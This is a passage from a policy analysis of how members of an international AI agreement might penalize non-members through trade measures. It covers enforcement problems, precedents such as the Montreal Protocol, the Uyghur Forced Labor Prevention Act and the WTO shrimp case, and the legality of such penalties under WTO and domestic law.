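Members of an AI agreement could also refuse goods and services that a non-member produces with its own AI. This would put pressure on a country that no longer needs members' chips but still depends on selling to them. Members could enforce the penalty fairly well against a chatbot but hardly at all against a car, because they can't tell from a finished car which model helped design it. The most workable version penalizes a non-member's goods regardless of what AI went into them, so members don't have to trace its use.

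### Why members would want it

Suppose a non-member sells members $2 billion of AI services and $400 billion of goods a year, and its companies use domestic AI to design a quarter of those goods. If members ban its AI services, it could lose $2 billion in annual sales. If they extend the ban to goods designed with its AI, it could lose another $100 billion. South Korea was in a similar position under the ozone treaty because of its electronics exports.

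Such a ban would also protect members' manufacturers. If an outsider's untested models find new drugs faster, its drug companies gain an advantage over competitors in member states, which have to wait for tested models.

Penalizing these goods would do very little for safety directly. A car designed with an untested model may be as safe as any other, and blocking its import does not stop anyone from using the same model to make a weapon. Member governments would have to justify higher car prices to their voters as a way of changing another government's policy.

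### What an official could check

| What members penalize | What an official can check | How a seller gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to an outsider's model | Whether the app or website works in member countries | Resells the model under another name |
| Software with the model inside | The developer's declaration, the servers the software contacts, the model's weights | Fine-tunes and renames the model, or trains a new one on its outputs |
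| Services delivered with the model | Contracts and usage logs | Runs an open-weight copy on a computer the auditor never sees |
| Goods designed or made with its help | Country of origin, and design records if the exporter hands them over | Leaves the model out of the records |

Direct access to outsiders' AI is the easiest to block. A regulator can order app stores to drop an app and internet providers to block a website, then test whether the blocks work. Some people will get access anyway, but a large company can't easily build its business on a service it has to reach in secret.

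Open weights are a bigger gap. In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan barred government staff from using the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. A few days earlier, Microsoft and Amazon had begun offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their own servers. This was no problem for governments worried about data reaching China, since the data stayed with an American company, but it would defeat a ban meant to keep untested models out of member states. Closing the gap would also put little financial pressure on China, because DeepSeek gives the weights away.

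A regulator can require software developers to name the models they use and can watch which servers their products contact, but a seller can hide the connection by routing it through a company in a third country. If the regulator can get the product's weights, it can compare them with published ones. This will often expose fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, because most of the weights barely change. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a fine-tuned R1 that answered questions the original had avoided because of Chinese censorship. Perplexity named it R1 1776, but a company that wanted to hide the model's origin could have chosen an unrelated name and kept the weights private.

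Training on the outputs of an outsider's model is harder to detect than copying its weights. A developer asks the outsider's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities, but its weights may look nothing like the original's. Members would also have to decide how much of this training makes a model count as an outsider's.

Services leave even less to inspect. If an accounting firm abroad emails a report to a client, nothing passes through customs. A regulator can ask for the firm's contracts and logs, but they won't show that an employee used a downloaded model on a laptop.

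A customs officer can check a car, its papers and its country of origin, but none of these show whether an outsider's AI was used to make it. Similarly, a chemist can identify the molecule in a drug but can't tell from it whether a person or a model found it. Members would also need to define "made with". A definition that covers a seat supplier whose office staff wrote emails with the outsider's chatbot would cover nearly every car in the world. A narrower definition, such as drugs whose molecule a model chose, is much easier to defend, but enforcing it depends on design records that only the exporter has.

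### The ozone treaty's attempt

The members of the Montreal Protocol considered a similar ban but abandoned the idea. In UNEP's text of the treaty, paragraph 4 of Article 4 gave them five years from January 1989 to decide whether they could ban or restrict non-members' goods that were made with ozone-depleting chemicals but did not contain them. If they could, they would list the goods. In November 1992 they asked the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to study the question.

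The panel answered in July 1993, in UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993). Officials could check a few products for CFC residue with a portable gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a sample into its chemicals. But governments had not agreed on how to take samples or how much residue would prove that a factory had used CFCs, and some tests would destroy the product. Most goods, including electronics cleaned with CFCs and plastics released from their molds with the help of CFCs, had little or no residue.

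Officials would therefore have had to inspect factories abroad, which would have required the cooperation of the exporting companies and their governments. They also would not have known which factories to inspect, because virtually any product in trade might have a part made with the chemicals, and no customs code could separate those products from the rest.

The panel also thought the ban would come too late. Members could not have adopted a list before their 1994 meeting, so the ban would have started in late 1996, months after industrialized countries were due to give up CFCs. Nearly every country that manufactured such goods on a large scale had already joined. The panel questioned whether another restriction would do much to persuade the rest to join, since they already faced bans on the chemicals and on products containing them.

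A panel co-chair, Stephen Andersen, explained all this to delegates in Geneva that summer, and they recommended dropping the ban, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1993). By the members' November meeting in Bangkok, the panel had taken a firmer position, reporting that further restrictions would not encourage outsiders to join (UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993)). The members agreed, concluding in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asking the panel to review the issue regularly. None of the later decisions listed in UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties* mentions the issue in its title.

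So the members dropped a ban that they could not enforce and hardly needed. Under an AI agreement without China, a similar ban would be just as hard to enforce but much more necessary, because one of the world's largest manufacturers would be outside the agreement. CFCs were also being phased out in 1993, whereas companies use AI for more of their work each year.

A narrower ban was possible even then. In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned sales of certain nonessential products "containing or produced with CFCs", according to its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993). Members of an AI agreement could similarly start with a few products that rely heavily on AI, such as new drugs and self-driving software.

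### Guilty until the importer proves otherwise

The United States has since found a way to ban goods over how they were made without having to prove how each shipment was made. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, customs officers presume that forced labor went into anything that comes wholly or partly from China's Xinjiang region or from a company on a government list, unless the importer proves otherwise.

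*New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works under guidance that customs officials published in June. If officers only suspect a link to Xinjiang or a listed company, the importer has 30 days to show that the link does not exist, or to accept the link and present "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody used forced labor. If officers have established the link, they exclude the goods, and the importer has 180 days to export them, destroy them or protest. Officers are unlikely to accept sworn statements, untranslated documents or incomplete information about a supplier's own suppliers. If an importer accepts the link, missing records from a single supplier can cause the whole request to fail.

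Customs officers had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth about $3.81 billion by early 2026, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). They stopped about 7,325 in fiscal year 2025 and released only about 6.5 percent of those. They released a larger share at first, about 2,700 of the first 6,000 or so by December 2023, according to the research company Kharon.

It is less clear whether enforcement is growing. Troutman counts over 50 percent more stopped shipments in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, but The Capitol Forum, a news service, found a 40 percent drop between March and July compared with the same months a year earlier. Recently stopped shipments also seem to be worth much less. *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (Miller, 2026) gives the same $3.81 billion total as Troutman, with only $69 million of it from the last quarter of 2025. McAllister and colleagues count 17,651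 shipments detained from October 2024 to April 2026, worth $295 million in total. That count is very hard to reconcile with Troutman's total of about 18,000 since 2022. On any of these figures, officers stop a tiny fraction of American imports, so the law works mainly by making companies afraid to buy from Xinjiang.

The presumption is workable because it depends on a place and a list of companies, and officers can find evidence linking goods to either. They can use isotopic testing, which analyzes a material's chemical makeup, to check where it came from. They can also trace materials through other countries. In Kharon's figures, Vietnam accounted for 34 percent of inspected shipments, the same share as China.

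An importer facing a similar presumption about AI would have to prove that nobody along the supply chain had used the outsider's model. A carmaker could produce invoices for an approved model and logs of its engineers' work, but these would not rule out someone running a downloaded model on a laptop. Accepting such records as proof would make cheating easy, but if officials demanded more, they would end up banning almost everything.

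Trager and colleagues mention a method from forestry that might help a little. Wood sold under the Forest Stewardship Council's label passes only between certified companies, because nobody can tell sustainably harvested wood from other wood by looking. Digital files have the same problem, but developers can mark them to show where they came from. A licensed model could sign each design file it produces. The signature would prove that an engineer used the licensed model, but not that the engineer used no other model.

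### Bans on named suppliers

Officials can avoid some of these arguments by naming the companies whose products they will not accept. The Xinjiang list reached 190 names on October 29, 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security added three Chinese genetics companies, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). The department had added 43 names in July, the list's largest single expansion. It accused the three companies of helping Xinjiang's government monitor ethnic minorities with genetic data. Exporters may reasonably worry that a list created for one purpose will be used for others.

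American rules on connected vehicles, issued in January 2025, take a similar approach to software. From model year 2027, they bar cars whose self-driving or internet-connection software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control. Carmakers have to declare that they comply, so they need to know who wrote their software. But the rules cover only what is in the car, not the tools engineers used to design it, and they exempt most open-source software. If members of an AI agreement copied that exemption for open-weight models, they would let in many of the models they wanted to keep out.

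A listed company can also avoid the penalty by setting up a new company or selling through a partner. A list puts pressure on a government only if the listed companies matter to it, and a national champion is more likely to matter than a small software firm.

The European Union's AI Act covers some foreign services without relying on a list. It applies to companies outside the Union if people inside it use their AI systems' output. For example, a European employer might pay a foreign contractor to rank job applicants with AI. The regulator can start with the employer, which has an office in the Union and a copy of the contract. This is probably the best available check on services, though it works only if the client knows that the contractor uses AI.

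The Act would be a poor way to recruit governments because it penalizes companies, not countries. It is also doubtful that a car counts as the "output" of a model that helped design it, since the Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.

### Certifying whole countries

Customs officers already record where each import comes from. If members certified whole countries, as Trager and colleagues propose, officers would only need to check whether the country of origin had a certificate.

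Trager and colleagues compare this to shipping as well as aviation. The International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well countries regulate their ships. Ports can turn away or detain ships from a country that falls short, and ships from other countries risk costly inspections and delays if they have called at that country's ports. Members of an AI agreement could similarly inspect a certified country's companies if they do a lot of business with uncertified AI developers.

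The US government is already trying something similar with forced labor. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative found that 54 economies had failed to ban imports made with forced labor and six more did not effectively enforce their bans. It proposed duties of mostly 10 to 12.5 percent on goods from all 60, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026). Officials would not need to find forced labor in any particular shipment, because the duty would depend on the exporting government's laws and how well it enforces them. That would give governments a direct reason to change their laws, but it would also penalize exporters that have never used forced labor.

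Country certificates do not show whether a German car was designed with a Chinese AI model. Germany would have to police its own carmakers, which it could do better than a foreign customs officer because its inspectors can enter their offices and its courts can fine them. The inspectors would still struggle to find a downloaded model that an engineer wanted to hide.

### What it would cost on one car

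Suppose a carmaker in a non-member country sells members an electric car with parts from 200 suppliers. Under a presumption like the one for Xinjiang, the importer would need design records from every supplier. If each supplier independently has a 99 percent chance of providing complete records, the chance that all 200 do so is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 percent.

Country certificates are more promising. Members could charge a 10 percent duty, or $2,000, on every car from an uncertified country without asking for any design records. Suppose the carmaker sells members 100,000 cars a year, and sales fall by 10,000 for each $1,000 increase in the price buyers pay. The cost then depends on how much of the duty the carmaker absorbs.

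| Yearly effect | Carmaker absorbs half | Buyers pay all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cars sold | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| Members' buyers | −$95 million | −$180 million |
| Members' governments | +$180 million | +$160 million |
| Buyers and governments together | +$85 million | −$20 million |
| Carmaker, if it earns $1,500 a car before the duty | −$105 million | −$30 million |

The right-hand column is probably closer to what would happen, at least at first. American buyers paid nearly all of the tariffs that the United States put on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019. In that case the members' car buyers lose six times as much as the carmaker, and the pressure on its government is modest. (The table leaves out members' own carmakers, which could sell more cars and charge more for them.)

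The carmaker might try to avoid the duty by assembling its cars in a certified country. Members could respond by charging the duty on the parts from the uncertified country. If those parts were worth $8,000, the duty would be $800. Many trade agreements already require customs officers to trace where parts come from, which is far easier than tracing a model.

Members could also let individual carmakers prove that they had used only approved models for parts such as the driving software and the battery. If the audits cost $30 million a year, a company selling 100,000 cars a year would pay $300 a car and avoid the $2,000 duty. For a company selling 10,000, the audits would cost $3,000 a car, so it would pay the duty instead. The audits and the duty would cost the same for a company selling 15,000.

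This exemption would be fairer, but it would weaken recruitment because the biggest exporters, which have the most influence over their government, would no longer need that government to join the agreement. Members can offer the exemption if they mainly want to protect their own companies from competitors using untested AI, but they should probably refuse it if they want the government to join. Without the exemption, the duty would fall even on a carmaker that used no AI, and that carmaker's government would have good reason to call it an ordinary tariff and respond with one of its own.

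## Are such penalties legal?

Most of these penalties break the ordinary rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), so their legality depends on exceptions. A ban on AI products that have failed a safety test has a good chance of qualifying for one. A flat tariff on all goods from a country outside the agreement would very probably not qualify. A refusal to export chips depends on a security exception that WTO judges read more narrowly than the US government does. But a government that loses a WTO case can now avoid the consequences fairly easily.

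| Penalty | Main rules it breaks | Best exception | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tariff on non-members | Equal treatment of WTO members; tariff ceilings | Protecting human life or health | Most of the taxed goods have nothing to do with AI |
| Ban on goods made with non-members' AI | Equal treatment; ban on import prohibitions | Protecting human life or health | The goods themselves may be harmless |
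| Refusal to export chips | Ban on export prohibitions; equal treatment | Security | Needs a military link or an international emergency |

These rules protect only WTO members, which include China, India and Russia but not Iran or North Korea. States that join an AI agreement can give up some of their trade rights against each other. But a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, as de Anzizu notes, so a WTO member that stays out of the agreement keeps all of its WTO rights.

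### A flat tariff on non-members

WTO members promise to treat each other's goods equally and to keep their tariff on each product at or below an agreed ceiling. Suppose a country charges 3 percent on bicycles and its ceiling is 5 percent. If it adds 2 percentage points for states outside an AI agreement, it stays within the ceiling but treats their bicycles worse than everyone else's. If it adds 4 points, it breaks both promises.

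China cited both rules in its 2018 complaint about American tariffs, according to the US Trade Representative's case summary, *Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China*. The United States replied that it was protecting public morals, because China was taking American technology unfairly. In 2020 a panel, the group of experts that first hears a WTO case, ruled for China because the United States had not explained how taxing the goods it chose would protect public morals. Members of an AI agreement would have just as much trouble justifying a tariff on goods unrelated to AI, such as shirts.

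Brazil has now challenged a set of American duties, one of which is even closer to a recruitment tariff. It is a 12.5 percent charge linked to forced labor, and it resulted from the investigation of 60 economies' import laws described earlier. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States blocked Brazil's first panel request on November 24. A government can block a request only once, so Brazil will get its panel if it asks again.

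States could lawfully favor members by forming a free-trade area that admits only countries that accept the AI rules. Trade law lets the countries in such an area remove tariffs on nearly all their trade with each other and keep charging outsiders the usual rates. In the bicycle example, an outsider's bicycles would then cost 3 percent more than a member's at the border, a bigger disadvantage than Nordhaus's 2 percent tariff. But free-trade agreements take years to negotiate, and the United States and the European Union have never managed to conclude one with each other.

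### What the shrimp case allows

The WTO's general exceptions let governments break the ordinary rules to protect public morals, human life or health, exhaustible natural resources and a few other things. A government that uses an exception must also show that it is not discriminating arbitrarily between countries in similar conditions or hiding protectionism.

The most important case for recruitment concerns shrimp. Under a 1989 law, the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from drowning in fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, agreed that turtles were an exhaustible resource and that the law was a reasonable way to protect them. It ruled against the United States because of the way officials applied the law:

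- They insisted on essentially the same rules as in the United States, whatever the conditions in the exporting country.
- They turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used a turtle-safe net.
- They negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious effort to negotiate with the four that complained.
- They gave some countries three years to adapt and others four months.
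- They gave governments no hearing and no written reasons when they refused certification.

The United States kept the ban but began accepting other methods that protected turtles equally well. It also offered technical help and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The judges said the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to wait for an agreement.

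A government can make access to its market depend on another government's policy, which is the central idea of a recruitment penalty. Members of an AI agreement would need to offer outsiders serious talks before penalizing them, and to accept foreign safety rules that work as well as their own. The EU's fishing warnings, with their action plans and extended deadlines, come close to this model. Amodei's proposed coalition would have more trouble, because it would be hard to justify penalizing a country that tests its AI models properly but isn't a democracy.

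The shrimp ruling also makes it harder to justify a duty on all of a non-member's cars, including those from carmakers that used only approved AI. A panel would probably compare those carmakers to the boats with turtle-safe nets and ask why they should pay the duty.

### Goods and services made with outsiders' AI

A ban on cars designed with a non-member's AI would break the general rule against import prohibitions. Members might avoid that rule by applying the ban to their own cars too, but they would then have to show that they treat imports no worse than "like" domestic products. Two cars are probably alike if they differ only in the software used to design them.

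A ban on "untested AI", wherever it comes from, would be easier to defend than a ban on "non-members' AI". *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (2026) describes a case in which China challenged American clean-energy tax credits that paid more for using domestic parts. The panel treated the foreign and domestic products as alike because the credits distinguished between them only by origin. A ban on non-members' AI also distinguishes between products only by origin.

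To use the exception for life or health, members would have to show that the ban is necessary. Judges consider how much the ban helps, how much trade it blocks and whether a milder measure would work as well. A ban on untested self-driving software should pass. A ban on cars with seats designed using an untested model would be much harder to defend, because it would make people safer only if it persuaded the non-member's government to change its laws. The shrimp ban also put pressure on governments, but the fishing it discouraged was itself killing turtles.

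The exception for public morals might also justify such penalties. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that Europeans' objections to cruel hunting could justify a ban on seal products, although it found fault with the ban's exemptions. Members might argue that their citizens object just as strongly to reckless AI development, but no panel has considered that argument.

Chatbots and cloud computing mostly fall under a separate WTO agreement on services. Members must treat each other's service companies equally unless they listed an exemption, but they choose which sectors to open. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled on Antigua and Barbuda's complaint against an American ban on online gambling. The United States had opened that sector, so a total ban counted as a quota of zero. The judges accepted that the ban protected public morals, but the United States lost because it had not shown that the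 ban also applied to American companies taking bets on horse races. Members that ban untested chatbots would have to test their own developers' chatbots just as strictly.

### Refusing to export chips

The WTO's ban on trade prohibitions and its duty to treat members equally both cover exports as well as imports. The ban also applies to export licenses that officials can refuse. Aaronson warns that controls on advanced chips could violate the equal-treatment duty. Cloud computing is legally easier to withhold, because the services agreement mainly protects foreign companies that sell services, not foreign customers who want to buy them. It is unsettled whether downloaded model weights count as a good or a service.

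On December 12, 2022, China complained to the WTO about the American chip restrictions. Kanth (2022), in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, reports that China accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far. When Taiwan asked to join the talks, the US Trade Representative maintained in its reply that WTO rules do not allow anyone to review questions of national security.

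Four years later, the complaint does not seem to have moved past these first talks. China could have insisted on a panel, but the United States would have appealed any defeat. China may also not want a ruling that narrows the security exception, since it could need the same exception to defend its own mineral controls. In 2014 it lost a case over earlier limits on rare-earth exports, and it dropped those limits the following year.

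### Who decides what counts as security

The security exception lets a state do what "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain situations. These include trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms or military supplies, and war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies.

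A panel rejected that view in 2019, in the case *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to countries such as Kazakhstan. The panel said it had to decide for itself whether there was an emergency, which could mean armed conflict, a serious crisis between states or general instability in or around a country. A state can largely define its own security interests, as long as it does so in good faith and its measures have a plausible connection to them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 were clearly an emergency.

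The United States lost several similar cases in December 2022. Panels ruled that a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency that could justify US tariffs on steel and aluminum. Another panel ruled that American concern about freedoms in Hong Kong did not justify making Hong Kong's exporters label their goods as Chinese, partly because the two sides were still cooperating in many areas. The US government rejected all these rulings.

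The wording only partly covers AI risk. The clause on military supplies covers chips for an army or its contractors, but not chips for a bank's chatbot. To restrict chips for other buyers, members would have to point to an emergency. A biological attack planned with an outsider's model would probably count, but a forecast that AI will become dangerous in a few years probably would not, even if correct, because the clause covers measures taken during an emergency.

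The exception also works best against rivals. The United States could point to years of hostility with China, although it has weakened that argument by allowing sales of the H200 chip to China for a 25 percent fee. It could hardly claim an emergency in its relations with Brazil or Switzerland, yet friendly countries like these, with no leading AI developers, are probably the easiest to recruit.

A separate clause protects measures that states take to carry out their duties under the United Nations Charter. If the Security Council ordered every country to withhold chips from states outside an AI agreement, the legal problem would largely disappear. China and Russia can each veto such an order. Another advantage of the MIRI group's plan to have China as a founder is that China would have less reason to veto, though Russia would still have to be persuaded.

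### Russia's case against the carbon charge

The EU will soon have to defend its own penalty, the carbon border charge, at the WTO. Russia complained about the charge in May 2025, and the EU refused to hold talks. In July 2026 the EU blocked Russia's first request for a panel, but a second request takes effect automatically, as dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026) explains, and the WTO set up the panel in September. Russia argues that the charge is a trade barrier and that the free allowances the EU gives some of its companies are an export subsidy, according to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia's request* (2026). The EU is confident that both comply with WTO rules.

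The panel may never rule on whether a charge like this is lawful against an ordinary trading partner. The EU told the WTO in July that it had suspended its trade obligations to Russia to protect its essential security interests, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. If the EU relies on the security exception, the war in Ukraine gives it a much stronger case against Russia than it would have against India.

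### Appeals to a court with no judges

The WTO has not guaranteed a working appeals process since December 11, 2019, because the United States blocks the appointment of judges to the Appellate Body. On November 24, 2026, Colombia made the 102nd request to start filling the vacancies, on behalf of 132 members, and the United States refused again. It says the judges repeatedly invented rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

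A panel's ruling becomes binding only when WTO members adopt it, and they can't adopt it while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore stall the case by appealing to the WTO's appeals court, which has no judges. The United States did this with the clean-energy ruling in February 2026, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). The EU has often criticized this tactic, but Bahamas Trade Info's *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case* (2025) reports that the EU also appealed a ruling, over duties on Indonesian steel.

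Binding rulings don't guarantee compliance either. EEAS shows that the United States was still filing progress reports in July 2026 on a copyright case it lost in 2000. That month, the European Parliament blocked changes meant to carry out rulings on palm oil.

Some WTO members, including China and the EU but not the United States, have agreed to send appeals between them to arbitrators instead. If an AI agreement withheld chip-making machines from China, China could get a final ruling against the EU but not against the United States, even if Washington had pushed hardest for the ban.

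Such a ruling would still be slow. China complained in November 2024 about European duties on its electric cars, and RegFollower reports that the panel does not expect to finish before the second quarter of 2027. A penalty could therefore succeed or fail at recruiting a state before a panel ruled on whether it was legal.

### When a target may retaliate

An outsider may not lawfully retaliate just because it thinks a penalty is illegal. It must win its case, give the other side a reasonable time to comply and then ask the WTO for permission. Its retaliation can't exceed the harm it has suffered, so an outsider that loses $2 billion a year in sales to a ban can't respond by blocking $20 billion of imports. If the penalty fits an exception, the outsider has no right to retaliate.

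The losing side can also dispute the amount of retaliation. When Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate against the EU in March 2026, the EU sent the matter to arbitration, which prevents Indonesia from acting in the meantime, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the special DSB meeting, 19 March 2026* (2026). Even with permission to retaliate, small countries gain little. After the gambling case, arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by up to $21 million a year, far too little to make the United States change its law.

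An appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, also blocks lawful retaliation because it prevents a binding ruling. A 2021 EU law lets the bloc retaliate anyway against a country that appeals in this way and refuses arbitration. In 2018 China answered American tariffs with its own without waiting for a ruling. Members of an AI agreement should therefore expect a major power to retaliate whenever it chooses, and to call its action a security measure if it wants a legal justification.

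### Environmental treaties and the diamond waiver

No WTO member has brought a case against an environmental treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members. De Anzizu concludes that trade rules permit such restrictions if they match the ones members accept among themselves. This would allow members of an AI agreement to ban non-members' untested models, but not to ban non-members' tested models while buying tested models from each other.

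The treaties also give non-members a way to keep trading. Members of the wildlife trade treaty CITES may accept a non-member's permits if they are comparable to CITES permits. When smugglers began sending animals through non-members to make the trade look legal, members started to demand details of the authorities issuing the permits. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste allows trade with a non-member under a separate agreement with equivalent safeguards. These options, like the ozone treaty's exemption for non-members that comply, give non-members less reason to sue.

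The lack of legal challenges is only modest evidence that the bans are legal, because most countries joined these treaties and the outsiders had little trade to defend. China would have far more reason to challenge an AI agreement that excluded it.

Governments wanted more legal certainty for the Kimberley Process, which aims to keep diamonds that finance rebel groups off the market. Its members trade rough diamonds only with each other. In 2003 the WTO granted them a waiver, a temporary exemption from its rules, and it has renewed the waiver several times. The rules allow three-quarters of WTO members to approve a waiver, but in practice members wait until nobody objects. They could reach consensus on diamonds because hardly any government wanted to defend the banned trade.

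### Rewriting trade law or working within it

Nordhaus thinks it would be unwise to justify his climate tariff under an existing exception to trade law, because the tariff would then lack legitimacy and might not last. He wants "climate amendments" to international and domestic trade law that would allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. The effort of passing them would also show that climate change is an especially serious threat, and that governments should not use such tariffs for every good cause.

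His plan has a serious practical problem. WTO members can change the articles on equal treatment and tariff ceilings only if all of them agree. A flat tariff violates both articles, so every country the tariff is meant to pressure could veto the amendment.

In their 2026 proposal, *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, Mavroidis and Tarr add that the only two amendments the WTO has passed took about twenty years. They propose a club within the existing rules. Its members would commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and put high import tariffs and export taxes on trade with outsiders in carbon-intensive goods. They would also add a surcharge of up to 10 percent to most other imports from outsiders. Members that missed their targets would face tariffs too.

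The two rely on the exceptions for health and exhaustible resources, and on a ruling that limiting greenhouse gases helps conserve such a resource. Following the shrimp case, they let each country choose how to cut its emissions. They point out that a club requiring a carbon price would penalize Bhutan, which has net-zero emissions without one.

The climate club's proponents admit that it raises unsettled legal questions but believe a WTO panel would uphold it. This seems plausible for the tariffs on carbon-intensive goods but is doubtful for the general surcharge, which would also apply to goods that cause hardly any emissions. An AI agreement would have a weaker case for such a surcharge, because AI safety is not a natural resource. Members would have to rely mainly on the exception for protecting life or health, rather than the one for conserving natural resources.

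### Limits in members' own law

A government's own courts can stop a penalty much faster than the WTO can. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 law on economic emergencies does not allow the president to impose tariffs. A president who wanted to tax the goods of states outside an AI agreement would need another law. One option is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties in response to unfair foreign practices. It requires an investigation first, and officials would have to argue that weak AI rules abroad unreasonably burden American commerce. The duties that Brazil is challenging are based on this section.

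The emergency law lets a president block imports but exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped the Trump administration from banning the video app TikTok, and a foreign chatbot company could invoke it too. Congress passed a separate law against TikTok in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld.

American officials have much firmer authority to block chip exports, under a 2018 export control law. But the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which rules out a simple tax on chips sold to outsiders. The ban also helps explain why H200 chips bound for China pass through the United States, where they are subject to an import tariff.

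In the EU, the legal form of a penalty determines how many governments must agree to it. Ordinary tariffs and the carbon border charge need only a qualified majority, but foreign policy sanctions need every government's consent. A single government could therefore veto EU sanctions on a non-member of an AI agreement. National authorities issue most export licenses, so the Dutch government could block exports of ASML's machines even if other EU countries objected.
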